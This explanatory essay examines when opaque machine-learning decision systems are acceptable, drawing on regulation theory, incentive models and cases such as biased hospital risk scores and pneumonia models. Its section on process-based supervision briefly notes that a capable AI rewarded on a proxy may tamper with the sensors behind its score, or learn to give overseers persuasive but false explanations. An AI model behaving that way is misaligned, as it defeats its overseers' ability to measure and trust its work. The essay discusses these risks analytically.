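# Black-box decision systems: when opacity is acceptable and when an explanation is required

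## What a black-box decision system is

A black-box decision system is a computer system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it turns one into the other, either because the process is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. Many of the systems that score loan applicants, flag credit card fraud, rank search results and filter spam are black boxes. Most come from machine learning, in which developers supply examples and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure works out the rest. The resulting system can perform well even though its developers cannot explain why it turned down a particular applicant. Statisticians, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have disagreed for at least a quarter of a century about when the lack of an explanation matters.

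Older decision software worked differently. Florida's ACCESS platform, which handles eligibility for public benefits, runs on rules that programmers wrote out in code. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call such systems hand-coded. They can go badly wrong, and the failures of the American benefits platforms typically came from rules that somebody had coded incorrectly. But an investigator could go and find the rule. (Not always easily: thousands of intersecting rules can be more than anyone can keep in mind, so complexity did not arrive with machine learning.)

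### How training finds a function

The standard method for a yes-or-no decision is supervised learning, in which the developers supply past cases together with the right answers. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) writes the quantity that training tries to make small as

$$\hat{L}(h,S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(X_i),Y_i\big)$$

Here $S$ is the training set, a list of $n$ past cases. $X_i$ is the information about case $i$, and $Y_i$ is its label, the correct answer. $h$ is a candidate function, and $h(X_i)$ is its prediction for case $i$. The loss function $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer, and $\hat{L}$ is the average loss over the $n$ cases. Training searches a large set of candidate functions for one with a low average loss. The textbook name for this is empirical risk minimisation (*PAC Learning is just Bipartite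 Matching (Sort of)*, 2025). A common variant adds a penalty for complexity to the average loss.

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans, 100 of which ended in default. Each record holds the borrower's income, age and home address, and a label of 1 if the borrower repaid or 0 if not. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses the same three inputs in a similar example. The lender counts each wrong prediction as a loss of 1 and each right one as 0. A function that predicts repayment for everybody has an average loss of 0.10. An income cut-off that misses 40 defaulters and wrongly turns away 40 good borrowers has an average loss of 0.08. To search for a better function, an optimiser might work on a neural network, which is a large web of adjustable numbers called "weights". It changes the weights in many small steps that tend to lower the average loss, and arrives at a function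 that misses 50 defaulters and turns away nobody who would have repaid. The lender keeps this function because its average loss is the lowest of the three, at 0.05.

Now suppose the lender decides that missing a defaulter is five times as bad as turning away a good borrower. The network's average loss becomes 50 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.25, and the income cut-off's becomes (40 × 5 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.24. The cut-off now has the lower loss, so the optimiser would have to keep searching and would arrive at a different function. The lender's choice of loss therefore affects which function is selected, but the lender doesn't write the function under either loss.

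According to Zednik, developers choose the general architecture, the learning algorithm and the data. They do not typically choose the final weights, and to that extent they do not determine how the system solves the problem. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because the learning algorithm can find subtle and unintuitive solutions that nobody would have thought to program.

The lender cares more about future applicants than past ones, so it wants to lower the expected loss, $L(h)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)]$, which is the average loss over all the cases that the same source could produce. Nobody can compute this directly, so developers keep some cases out of training and measure the loss on those. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that future applicants resemble past ones.

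Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of labelled answers. The system acts, receives a number that scores what followed, and changes to increase its total reward. The designers specify the reward, and the system learns which actions to take through training.

### The vocabulary

The *end state* is the result that the makers build a system to achieve, as written down in a loss function, reward, label or standard. The *route* is how the system gets from its input to its result. What the makers can write down is often a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they really want. For example, "repaid the last loan" is a proxy for "will be able to repay this one". A loss function also does not always measure a real loss. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, notes that people commonly design loss functions so that the best function will have a property they want. *Outcome-based*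 training rewards only the final result, while *process-based* training judges the steps as well or instead.

The *decision-maker* is the organisation or official that uses the system and answers for its decisions, here the lender. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about, here the applicant. *Validation* means testing a system on cases that were not used to train it, in the setting where it will run.

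*Opacity* is the degree to which a given person cannot know how a system reaches its results. Zednik takes the idea that opacity is relative to a person from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, for whom a system is opaque to somebody at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that bear on explaining it. The same loan system can be opaque to different degrees for a bank teller, an engineer and a regulator, who also need to know different things about it.

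People often confuse two responses to opacity. One is to use an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each result. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, uses a logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Auditors can read the weights and see which inputs raise a score. Rystrøm and colleagues call this a glass-box system. They consider such systems easier to audit than black boxes, but add that a regression with thousands of variables can still be too complex for a person to understand.

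A *post hoc explanation* is produced afterwards by a separate method, which leaves the black box unchanged. For example, the method might vary a refused applicant's income and address, measure how the score changes, and identify income as the most important factor. This explanation only approximates the black box's function and can be wrong about it. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the result. It is hardly in doubt with an interpretable model, because the auditor reads the same model that computes the score.

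What counts as an explanation is debatable. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, point out that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why a bank refused a loan, but explains it about as well as "because I said so" explains a refusal to a child. They say an explanation should be relevant to the purpose of the question and enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, but need only approximate the truth. An explanation could meet that last condition, which is much weaker than faithfulness, and still omit the decisive input.

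### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's paper *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical knowledge in the person examining the system, and a mismatch between how machine learning works at scale and how people reason. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one source does little for the others.

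Suppose the applicant asks how the system reached its refusal. If the lender knows but won't say, the remedy is disclosure, either to the public or in confidence to a regulator. If the lender publishes its code but the applicant can't read it, more disclosure won't help, and the applicant needs a plain account or an expert to act on their behalf. If the lender's own engineers can see every weight and still can't tell how the system reached its decision, neither publication nor education will help. Zednik observes that developers usually do have access to the weights and are often the first to call for further explanation. The remaining options are to build a simpler model, add a post hoc explanation, or rely on testing without trying to trace how the system reaches its decisions.

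A single system can be opaque for all of these reasons at once, and a law that requires a company to publish its source code addresses only the secrecy.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that people could understand in principle but not in practice from systems that no human, developer or user, is in a position to understand. A model might be opaque in practice simply because its makers retrain it every few weeks, faster than anyone can review it. Wood and Rebera think that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Humphreys's notion of what a person cannot know is less fixed, because it depends on that person's time, money and computing power. Better tools of analysis could therefore make more of a system knowable, so a claim that nobody can understand it should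 include a date.

### Kroll's objection

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that it is a mistake to call a system inscrutable, because people can always understand it at a higher level than its machinery. They can ask what its makers designed it to do and why they designed it that way. They can also measure its inputs, its outputs and the results of using it. An organisation that uses a system has judged it fit for some purpose, so it must have had reasons, and outsiders can demand them. They can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives those people rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. If there are no answers, Kroll calls it malpractice and considers the technology's supposed inscrutability an excuse.

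In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model could well learn that the quality of a borrower's clothes goes with income and hence with repayment. Even if the correlation were strong, a competent design review would reject the model, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and applicants could borrow a suit. The reviewers need to know the model's inputs and purpose, but they do not need a trace of its computation.

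This argument is convincing about responsibility but weaker as a case that black boxes do not exist. Kroll writes that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms, but also grants that learning technologies are generally difficult to understand at that level, and the two statements are hard to reconcile. An applicant can learn from design documents why the lender wanted to predict repayment and how often the predictions are right, but not why their own application failed. Kroll accepts this, and holds that explaining decisions one at a time is a poor way to govern a system because it misses unfairness that shows up only across groups, and because plausible explanations can accompany wrong answers. That may not satisfy an applicant who wants to know what to do differently next time. Kroll also concedes that the people who need the design records for a review generally cannot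 get them, so secrecy, the first of Burrell's sources of opacity, remains a problem.

### Breiman's two cultures

The dispute about whether the route from input to output matters is older than the current technology. Its classic statement is Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which described two cultures in data analysis. The data modelling culture assumes that a particular process produced the data, for example a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise, then estimates the weights and draws conclusions from them. The algorithmic culture treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on cases it has not seen. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture and thought they were making a mistake, because their conclusions were about the model's mechanism and could be wrong if the model was a poor copy of nature.

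As evidence, Breiman compared single decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read, with random forests, which take a vote among many such trees. On a data set for recognising letters of the alphabet, the forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4%. On diabetes data, it cut the rate only from 25.3% to 24.2%. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand afterwards.

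A readable model can mislead. In records of 155 hepatitis patients, predicting that everyone would survive gave an error rate of 20.6%, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression and 12.3% for a random forest. The regression's weights identified variables 7 and 11 as important, whereas the forest identified 12 and 17. A forest using either of those two variables alone had an error rate of 14.3%. A doctor who preferred the regression because it was easy to read would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which variables mattered.

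In a reply printed by the journal, David Cox accepted that pure prediction is sometimes best when new cases resemble the old ones, but pointed to questions about changed conditions, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Breiman agreed about those. Brad Efron replied that the post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, while most statistical surveys are meant to find causes. Much later, in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), Judea Pearl, who works on causal inference, was also unhappy with the paper's emphasis on prediction.

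Bruce Hoadley's reply bears most directly on the lender. He worked at Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company, and belonged by temperament to the algorithmic culture, which valued performance on a test sample. But clients insisted on scores they could interpret, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve them. Hoadley reported that a scorecard built from 27 characteristics slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. The result comes from one dataset and a company that sold scorecards, but it is enough to show that a more readable model is not always less accurate. The philosopher Alex John London has since argued for tolerating opacity where testing shows that a system works, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions.

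### The order of the questions

Someone who has to approve a system like the lender's should take the questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. The first is whether the organisation should specify an outcome at all, or whether it can write down a method for people or software to follow. If it specifies an outcome, the second is whether the label or loss function matches the outcome it actually wants. This has to be settled before testing the system on new cases in the place where it will run, because a test against the wrong label can't show whether the system achieves the intended outcome. The next step is to compare the system with an interpretable model built for the same task. If the interpretable model does as well, there is no need to decide how much opacity to tolerate. If the black box does better, the decision-maker has to work out what it owes to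 the decision subjects, which may be very little for a spam filter but, for a loan, may include reasons. If it gives reasons, someone has to check that they are faithful to what the system did.

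## Choosing whether to specify the outcome or the method

The lender specified an outcome, a low average loss, and kept the function its optimiser produced. It could instead have specified a method, such as "refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed a third of their income", for staff or ordinary software to follow. Regulators and employers faced this choice long before engineers did. The Code of Hammurabi required a builder to make the walls of a house solid but left the technique to him. Much of what regulators have learned since applies to machine learning.

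### Three kinds of rule

A *performance standard* states the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm decide how. A *design standard*, or technology-based standard, states which equipment or steps the firm must use. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) gives the example of plants growing beside a railway track. A regulator could require the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both are performance standards, because the railway can choose whether to mow, spray or pave. A design standard might require it to mow every month. The three-foot rule is easy to check, but a dry bush four feet away can still catch fire. The looser rule covers the problems the regulator wants to prevent, but it leads to arguments over what counts as a hazard.

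The case for performance standards is that firms know their own operations better than any regulator does, so they can choose the cheapest way to comply and switch when a better one comes along. President Clinton ordered US agencies to use performance standards where feasible, and President Bush kept the order. Design standards suit an industry in which most firms work in similar ways and the technology is stable, so one method fits nearly all of them. Small firms sometimes prefer design standards because finding out how to meet a target costs money. But a firm required to use a particular device has little reason to look for a better one.

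The difference between specifying the outcome and specifying the method is one of degree. A performance standard for a single pump may leave a firm almost no choice in how to meet it, and a standard for a whole nuclear plant may come with detailed instructions for the computer model that predicts the plant's safety.

Sometimes neither design standards, which govern a firm's actions, nor performance standards, which govern its output, will work. Inspectors at American meat plants used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes, and food plants vary too much for one set of instructions. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required each meat and poultry plant to write its own plan. The plant lists the hazards at every stage of processing, identifies the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point and keeps records that inspectors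 can read. This is management-based regulation, which governs a firm's planning. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) recommend choosing among the three approaches according to how much it costs the government to measure output and how alike the firms are. Performance standards are workable when output is cheap to measure, and design standards are workable when firms are similar. Management-based rules are best justified when output is hard to measure and firms differ.

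The obvious weakness of rules that require planning is that a firm can write a plan and then ignore it. Massachusetts has required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions, but not to carry out the plans. Even so, *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws of this kind, and less foodborne illness after the food safety rules took effect.

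Coglianese and Crum apply the same reasoning to AI. Regulators can test a car's AI-assisted braking system as they would any other braking system, since everyone agrees what brakes are for. A general-purpose language model has too many uses for a regulator to list the outputs that matter. They think design standards would not work well either, because such standards resemble hard coding and would remove the freedom that makes machine learning useful. That leaves management-based rules, which the EU's AI Act will impose on high-risk systems once that part of it applies. Such a rule would require the lender to document what its system is for, how it could fail and how the lender tests it. Kroll wants outsiders to see roughly the same records, and the lender could produce them even for a function that nobody can follow.

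### How performance standards go wrong

In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese, the law professor who wrote or co-wrote all three of those papers, describes four pitfalls: conflict, tunnel vision, "teaching to the test", and fraud and gaming. As an example of conflict, businesses and environmental groups have both sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over its emissions limits, although people sometimes expect flexible rules to cause fewer lawsuits.

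Tunnel vision means setting a standard for one goal and sacrificing another. US regulators required child-resistant containers for medicines and hazardous household products, but adults found the containers hard to open too. Many left their aspirin bottles open, which made it more likely that a child would be poisoned. Years later, regulators wrote a standard that also required adult access. Similarly, the original air bag test used crash dummies the size of an average adult man, and manufacturers built air bags that opened at speeds suited to a body of that size. These protected many people, but they killed children and small adults in front seats in otherwise minor accidents.

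Nobody cheated in either case, so stricter enforcement would have changed nothing. The regulators had to widen the test, which they did. The air bag standard now requires tests with dummies of several sizes, but it is still a performance standard.

"Teaching to the test" means meeting the letter of a standard in a way that undermines its purpose. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but according to the EPA, their onboard computers adjusted the fuel mix after a period on the road to make the engines more responsive, which raised emissions. The manufacturers denied that this was an illegal "defeat device" and settled for $83 million.

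Volkswagen is Coglianese's main example of fraud. According to his *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* in The Regulatory Review, the cars' computers apparently detected when a laboratory was measuring their emissions. Outside the laboratory, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as people had assumed from the legal limits. The company evaded the standard for seven years, until a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, puts the resulting judgment at $14.7 billion. Unlike the air bag rule, the emissions limit covered the right thing, but the EPA was checking it in the laboratory rather than on the road.

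These cases were all chosen because they went wrong. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) acknowledges that researchers have little evidence on how such standards perform in general, but still thinks regulators should sometimes use them. The cases nevertheless transfer well to machine learning, because a learning algorithm has more freedom than any carmaker and its search doesn't refer to the purpose behind the loss function.

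### Rewards for the part that can be measured

When employers pay for results, workers focus on what is measured and neglect the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem mathematically, and one of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

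In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total effort. The worker will willingly do a certain amount for a fixed wage, divided however the employer prefers, but will do more only for extra pay. The employer needs all the tasks done but can measure only some of them.

Suppose a teacher spends $b$ hours a day on basic skills and $h$ hours on higher-order thinking, and the tests measure only basic skills. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the day's teaching is worth $50\sqrt{bh}$ dollars to the school, so it is worth nothing if the teacher skips either task. Working $t=b+h$ hours costs the teacher the equivalent of $5(t-8)^2$ dollars, which is zero for an eight-hour day.

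On a fixed wage, the teacher works eight hours and splits them equally at the school's request. The value to the school is $50\sqrt{4\times4}=200$ dollars.

Now the school adds a bonus of $20 for each hour's worth of progress in basic skills. Moving an hour from thinking to basic skills earns the teacher $20 and is no more tiring, so the teacher moves all of them. The teacher also stays later, until the cost of an additional hour, $10(t-8)$ dollars, reaches $20 at ten hours. Basic skills therefore get ten hours instead of four, and test scores rise. But the value to the school is $50\sqrt{10\times0}=0$, and it owes $200 in bonuses. A smaller bonus doesn't help much. At $1 an hour, the teacher works 8.1 hours and still spends them all on basic skills.

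Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result for a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus.

Real teachers would not drop everything for a dollar. The result is so extreme because the model treats the two kinds of effort as perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a version without that assumption. If the school can measure progress in basic skills exactly, and the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus per hour is

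$$\alpha = B_1 - sB_2$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of one more hour on basic skills and on thinking, and $s$ is the hours on thinking that the teacher gives up for each hour added to basic skills. (In the paper, $s$ is a ratio of second derivatives of the cost function, $C_{12}/C_{22}$.) Suppose $B_1$ is $30 and $B_2$ is $40. If each added hour displaces half an hour of thinking, the best bonus is 30 − 20 = $10. If it displaces 45 minutes, the best bonus is zero. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −$10, which means the school should discourage test preparation. Noise in the test scores shrinks a positive bonus further, because a cautious teacher wants compensation for the risk. So to choose the strength of a reward, an employer has to know what else the worker would be doing, as well as how accurately the rewarded task is measured.

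The paper offers remedies besides weaker bonuses. An employer can put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another, and pay bonuses only for the first. It can also forbid competing activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that such constraints can replace rewards, and large organisations rely on them where performance is hard to assess. This is a good reason to specify a method.

An engineer has fewer of these remedies than a school. A fixed wage works for teachers because they will do decent work without an extra incentive. A neural network that starts from random weights learns nothing without a loss function, so the engineer can't weaken the incentive in the same way. The engineer can still add the missing task to the loss, limit what the network may do, or give it only the measurable part of the job.

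People do not always do worse when they are accountable for outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, randomly assigned to groups that included some accountable for process and some accountable for outcomes. Earlier research had suggested that outcome accountability tends to make judgments worse, but the tournament showed long-term benefits from it when conditions were uncertain and changing. Forecasting is well suited to outcome accountability because events settle who was right and forecasters have no important second task to neglect.

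### The same choice in machine learning

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun place machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. At the process end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each one, while at the outcome end, training adjusts the whole system at once.

People already trust many things because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, since it was impractical to launch many telescopes and count the failures. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by reasoning about the layer of sediment around them.

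MuZero is a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level without human games or hard-coded rules to learn from. It contains three neural networks. One turns the position into an internal state, one predicts the next state after a move, and one estimates how good a state is and which moves to try. Training adjusts all three together to maximise reward, so the internal states need not correspond to anything a player would recognise. The second network therefore isn't necessarily a readable model of the game, and labelling each network by its function doesn't make the system less opaque.

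Most systems fall between the two. An outcome-based search engine tunes everything to users' ratings of its results. A process-based one splits the judgment into questions, such as whether a page's author is an expert in the field, and trains a separate component to answer each. A mixed one keeps those components and uses the ratings only to weight their answers. Similarly, the lender could train one model to estimate income stability and another to estimate existing debts, then combine their estimates in a formula that its staff can read.

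Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to rely mostly on specifying the method. First, some tasks never provide the outcome data that training needs. Nobody can train a system on a policy's 30-year effects by waiting for the results, whereas data on what keeps people watching videos is plentiful. If engineers know only how to train on outcomes, AI will get better at holding attention faster than it gets better at policy. Second, if designers reward a proxy, a sufficiently capable system will eventually find unwanted ways to score well on it, such as tampering with the sensors that produce the score. This is harder when people understand what each component does and why it should work.

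Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge what they call "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, and end-to-end training replaced them. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that the structured systems do much worse on standard benchmarks and that nobody knows how to make them competitive. They also concede that an engineer can almost always improve a process-based system on any single measure by training the whole system on that measure, after which the parts soon lose their separate meanings. There are exceptions, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports one for mathematics problems. But a developer who insists on readable steps should expect worse performance, at least on the most closely watched measure.

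Readable steps may also give less insight than they appear to. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) discusses a version of the idea due to Holden Karnofsky, in which an AI could think unobserved for five hours and then propose sending a certain email. Overseers judge the proposal before it is carried out. This counts as supervising the process, even though nobody can follow the thinking. According to the post, this prevents one kind of harm, because training never rewards the system for what its actions go on to cause in the world. But training would instead reward the overseers' approval, so it would favour explanations that persuade them, and these could include misinformation where the overseers couldn't check a claim. The post also predicts that the method would make very advanced systems much less capable.

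One reader of Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay doubted that process-based systems are easier to predict. The reader expected to guess a system's failures better, if told what it was optimised for and in which environment, than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. On that view, people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome better. The tangled rules of the American benefits platforms give the argument some support, but it is little help to a loan officer who needs to find the fault in a particular decision.

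### When an outcome is enough

The regulators' cases, the multitask model and the arguments about process suggest five conditions under which a decision-maker can specify an outcome and leave the method open:

- Someone can measure the outcome, and can do so for all the cases that matter.
- The measure covers everything important, including what the system might sacrifice to improve it.
- Results arrive soon enough for someone to correct the system before it has done much harm.
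- Neither the system nor the people it deals with can easily raise the score without producing the result.
- When the system makes a mistake, someone can notice it and put it right.

A failed condition often shows what to add, such as a road test for Volkswagen's cars or a second requirement for the aspirin bottles. Specifying a method is an alternative only if somebody knows a method that works. Where nobody does and the outcome is also hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules.

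A chess engine meets all five conditions. The rules determine who has won, and winning is all its makers want. Games are short enough that the engine can train on millions of them. An engine that can only make legal moves cannot win without playing well, and a bad move can lose only one game. Its makers do not need to understand how it chooses moves. If they wanted the engine to teach beginners, however, its record of wins would be little evidence of whether anyone had learned, and they would have to specify something else.

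A spam filter nearly meets the conditions for specifying only the outcome. Users report spam within hours, so the provider can measure the filter's errors and correct them quickly. But users report junk that reaches their inbox far more often than genuine messages that don't, so their reports undercount the lost messages. Losing a job offer is also worse than seeing an advertisement, so the loss function should give lost messages more weight. Spammers will keep rewording their messages to get through, so a filter that did well last year may do badly now. The provider can deal with most of these problems by moving suspected spam to a folder that users can search. If the filter deleted messages instead, nobody would find the genuine ones it removed by mistake. With the folder and regular retraining, specifying the outcome is enough.

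Parole decisions are poorly suited to specifying only the outcome. Suppose a parole board wants a system to predict who will commit another crime, and its developers use arrest within three years of release as the label. They can observe this only for prisoners whom the board released, so nobody learns what the others would have done. Arrests also depend partly on where the police patrol, and the label leaves out things that a board normally has to consider, such as whether the prisoner has had a fair hearing. Each result takes three years to arrive, by which time the board has decided many more cases. If officials judge the board by the arrest rate among the people it releases, it can improve the figure by releasing almost nobody. Mistakes also can't be undone, whether a wrong prediction keeps someone in prison for years or the board releases someone it should have kept in and that person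 commits another crime.

This means that a low error rate on that label can't justify the system on its own, though the board's own members may not decide any better, because they get the same late and partial feedback. The board also has to specify some of the method, such as which facts may count and who must hear the prisoner before deciding. It has to defend those choices by argument, because the arrest figures can't show whether they were right.

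## Checking that the stated outcome is the one wanted

The label or loss function an organisation writes down nearly always leaves out part of what it wants. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) trace the need for explanations to this gap, which they call *incompleteness*.

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" distinguishes an incompletely specified goal from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how large the error is likely to be. A lender can do the same for a network that predicts whether borrowers will repay. If the network makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 new loans, its true error rate is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%, and with 100,000 loans the margin shrinks to about 0.14 points. But if some borrowers repaid only by falling behind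 on their rent, their loans are still labeled as repaid, so testing the network on more loans labeled this way would not reveal the missed rent.

Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and validated it so well in real use that they trust its results. Their examples include ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance, so high stakes alone do not make an explanation necessary. Explanations become useful when nobody can list all the ways a system might fail, when the idea of fairness is too abstract to write into the loss, or when the objective is only a proxy for the real goal. For example, a clinical system might pick the treatment that best controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to it.

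"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" describes explanations as one way to reveal gaps between the stated outcome and the one wanted. Sometimes a test against the right data is enough. For software that American hospitals use to allocate extra care, comparing risk scores with data on patients' health showed that it was predicting costs rather than illness.

### Cost in place of need

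Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but it was trained, without race as an input, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year.

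The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally sick. If $R$ is the score and $H$ is a measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions, an unbiased score would satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{White}] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}]$$

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia. The two groups' later costs, however, were roughly equal, at $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients with the median score.

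The software predicted costs, as it was trained to do, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

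| Training label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, and a model trained on any one of them predicts the other two outcomes reasonably well. But the choice of label can nearly double the share of Black patients in the top group. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

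The paper's headline figure, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. Because they used patients' actual health, which no model can predict perfectly, the figure measures the size of the gap and is not a forecast of what a new label would achieve.

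Outcome testing could have caught this fault without anyone tracing how the software reached its scores, but only by using data on health. The hospital already had the necessary diagnoses and laboratory results. The software would have passed a test against costs, even with the results broken down by race, and an interpretable model that predicted costs accurately would have had the same bias. Human review did little to correct it. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

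The manufacturer had plausible reasons for using cost as the label. One aim of these programmes is to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading products by how well they predicted costs. A reviewer who checked only whether the label was standard in the industry would have approved it.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

Data can mislead even when the label is the right one. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The label was death itself rather than a proxy. But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one of the models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

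The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The data therefore showed how likely patients were to die given the care they normally get, but the hospitals wanted to know how likely patients were to die if sent home. The two risks may be close for most patients, but for asthmatics the first is low and the second is high.

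The researchers noticed because this model was a list of rules that anyone could read, and one of the rules was that asthma lowered risk. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same thing. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as removing that input, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might be wrong. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could find the weight and change it.

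Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more flexible kind of interpretable model. It calculates the probability of death, $p$, from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, such as age, and doctors can look at each curve on its own. Each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of inputs, and doctors can view it as a heat map. To find a patient's risk, the model adds the values from the curves and heat maps to a baseline, $\beta_0$. Deleting or redrawing a suspicious curve doesn't change the others.

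The new model showed the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, probably for the same reason, and nobody had noticed those patterns in the 1990s. An odd flat stretch in the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently recorded every rate in that range as zero, meaning "normal".

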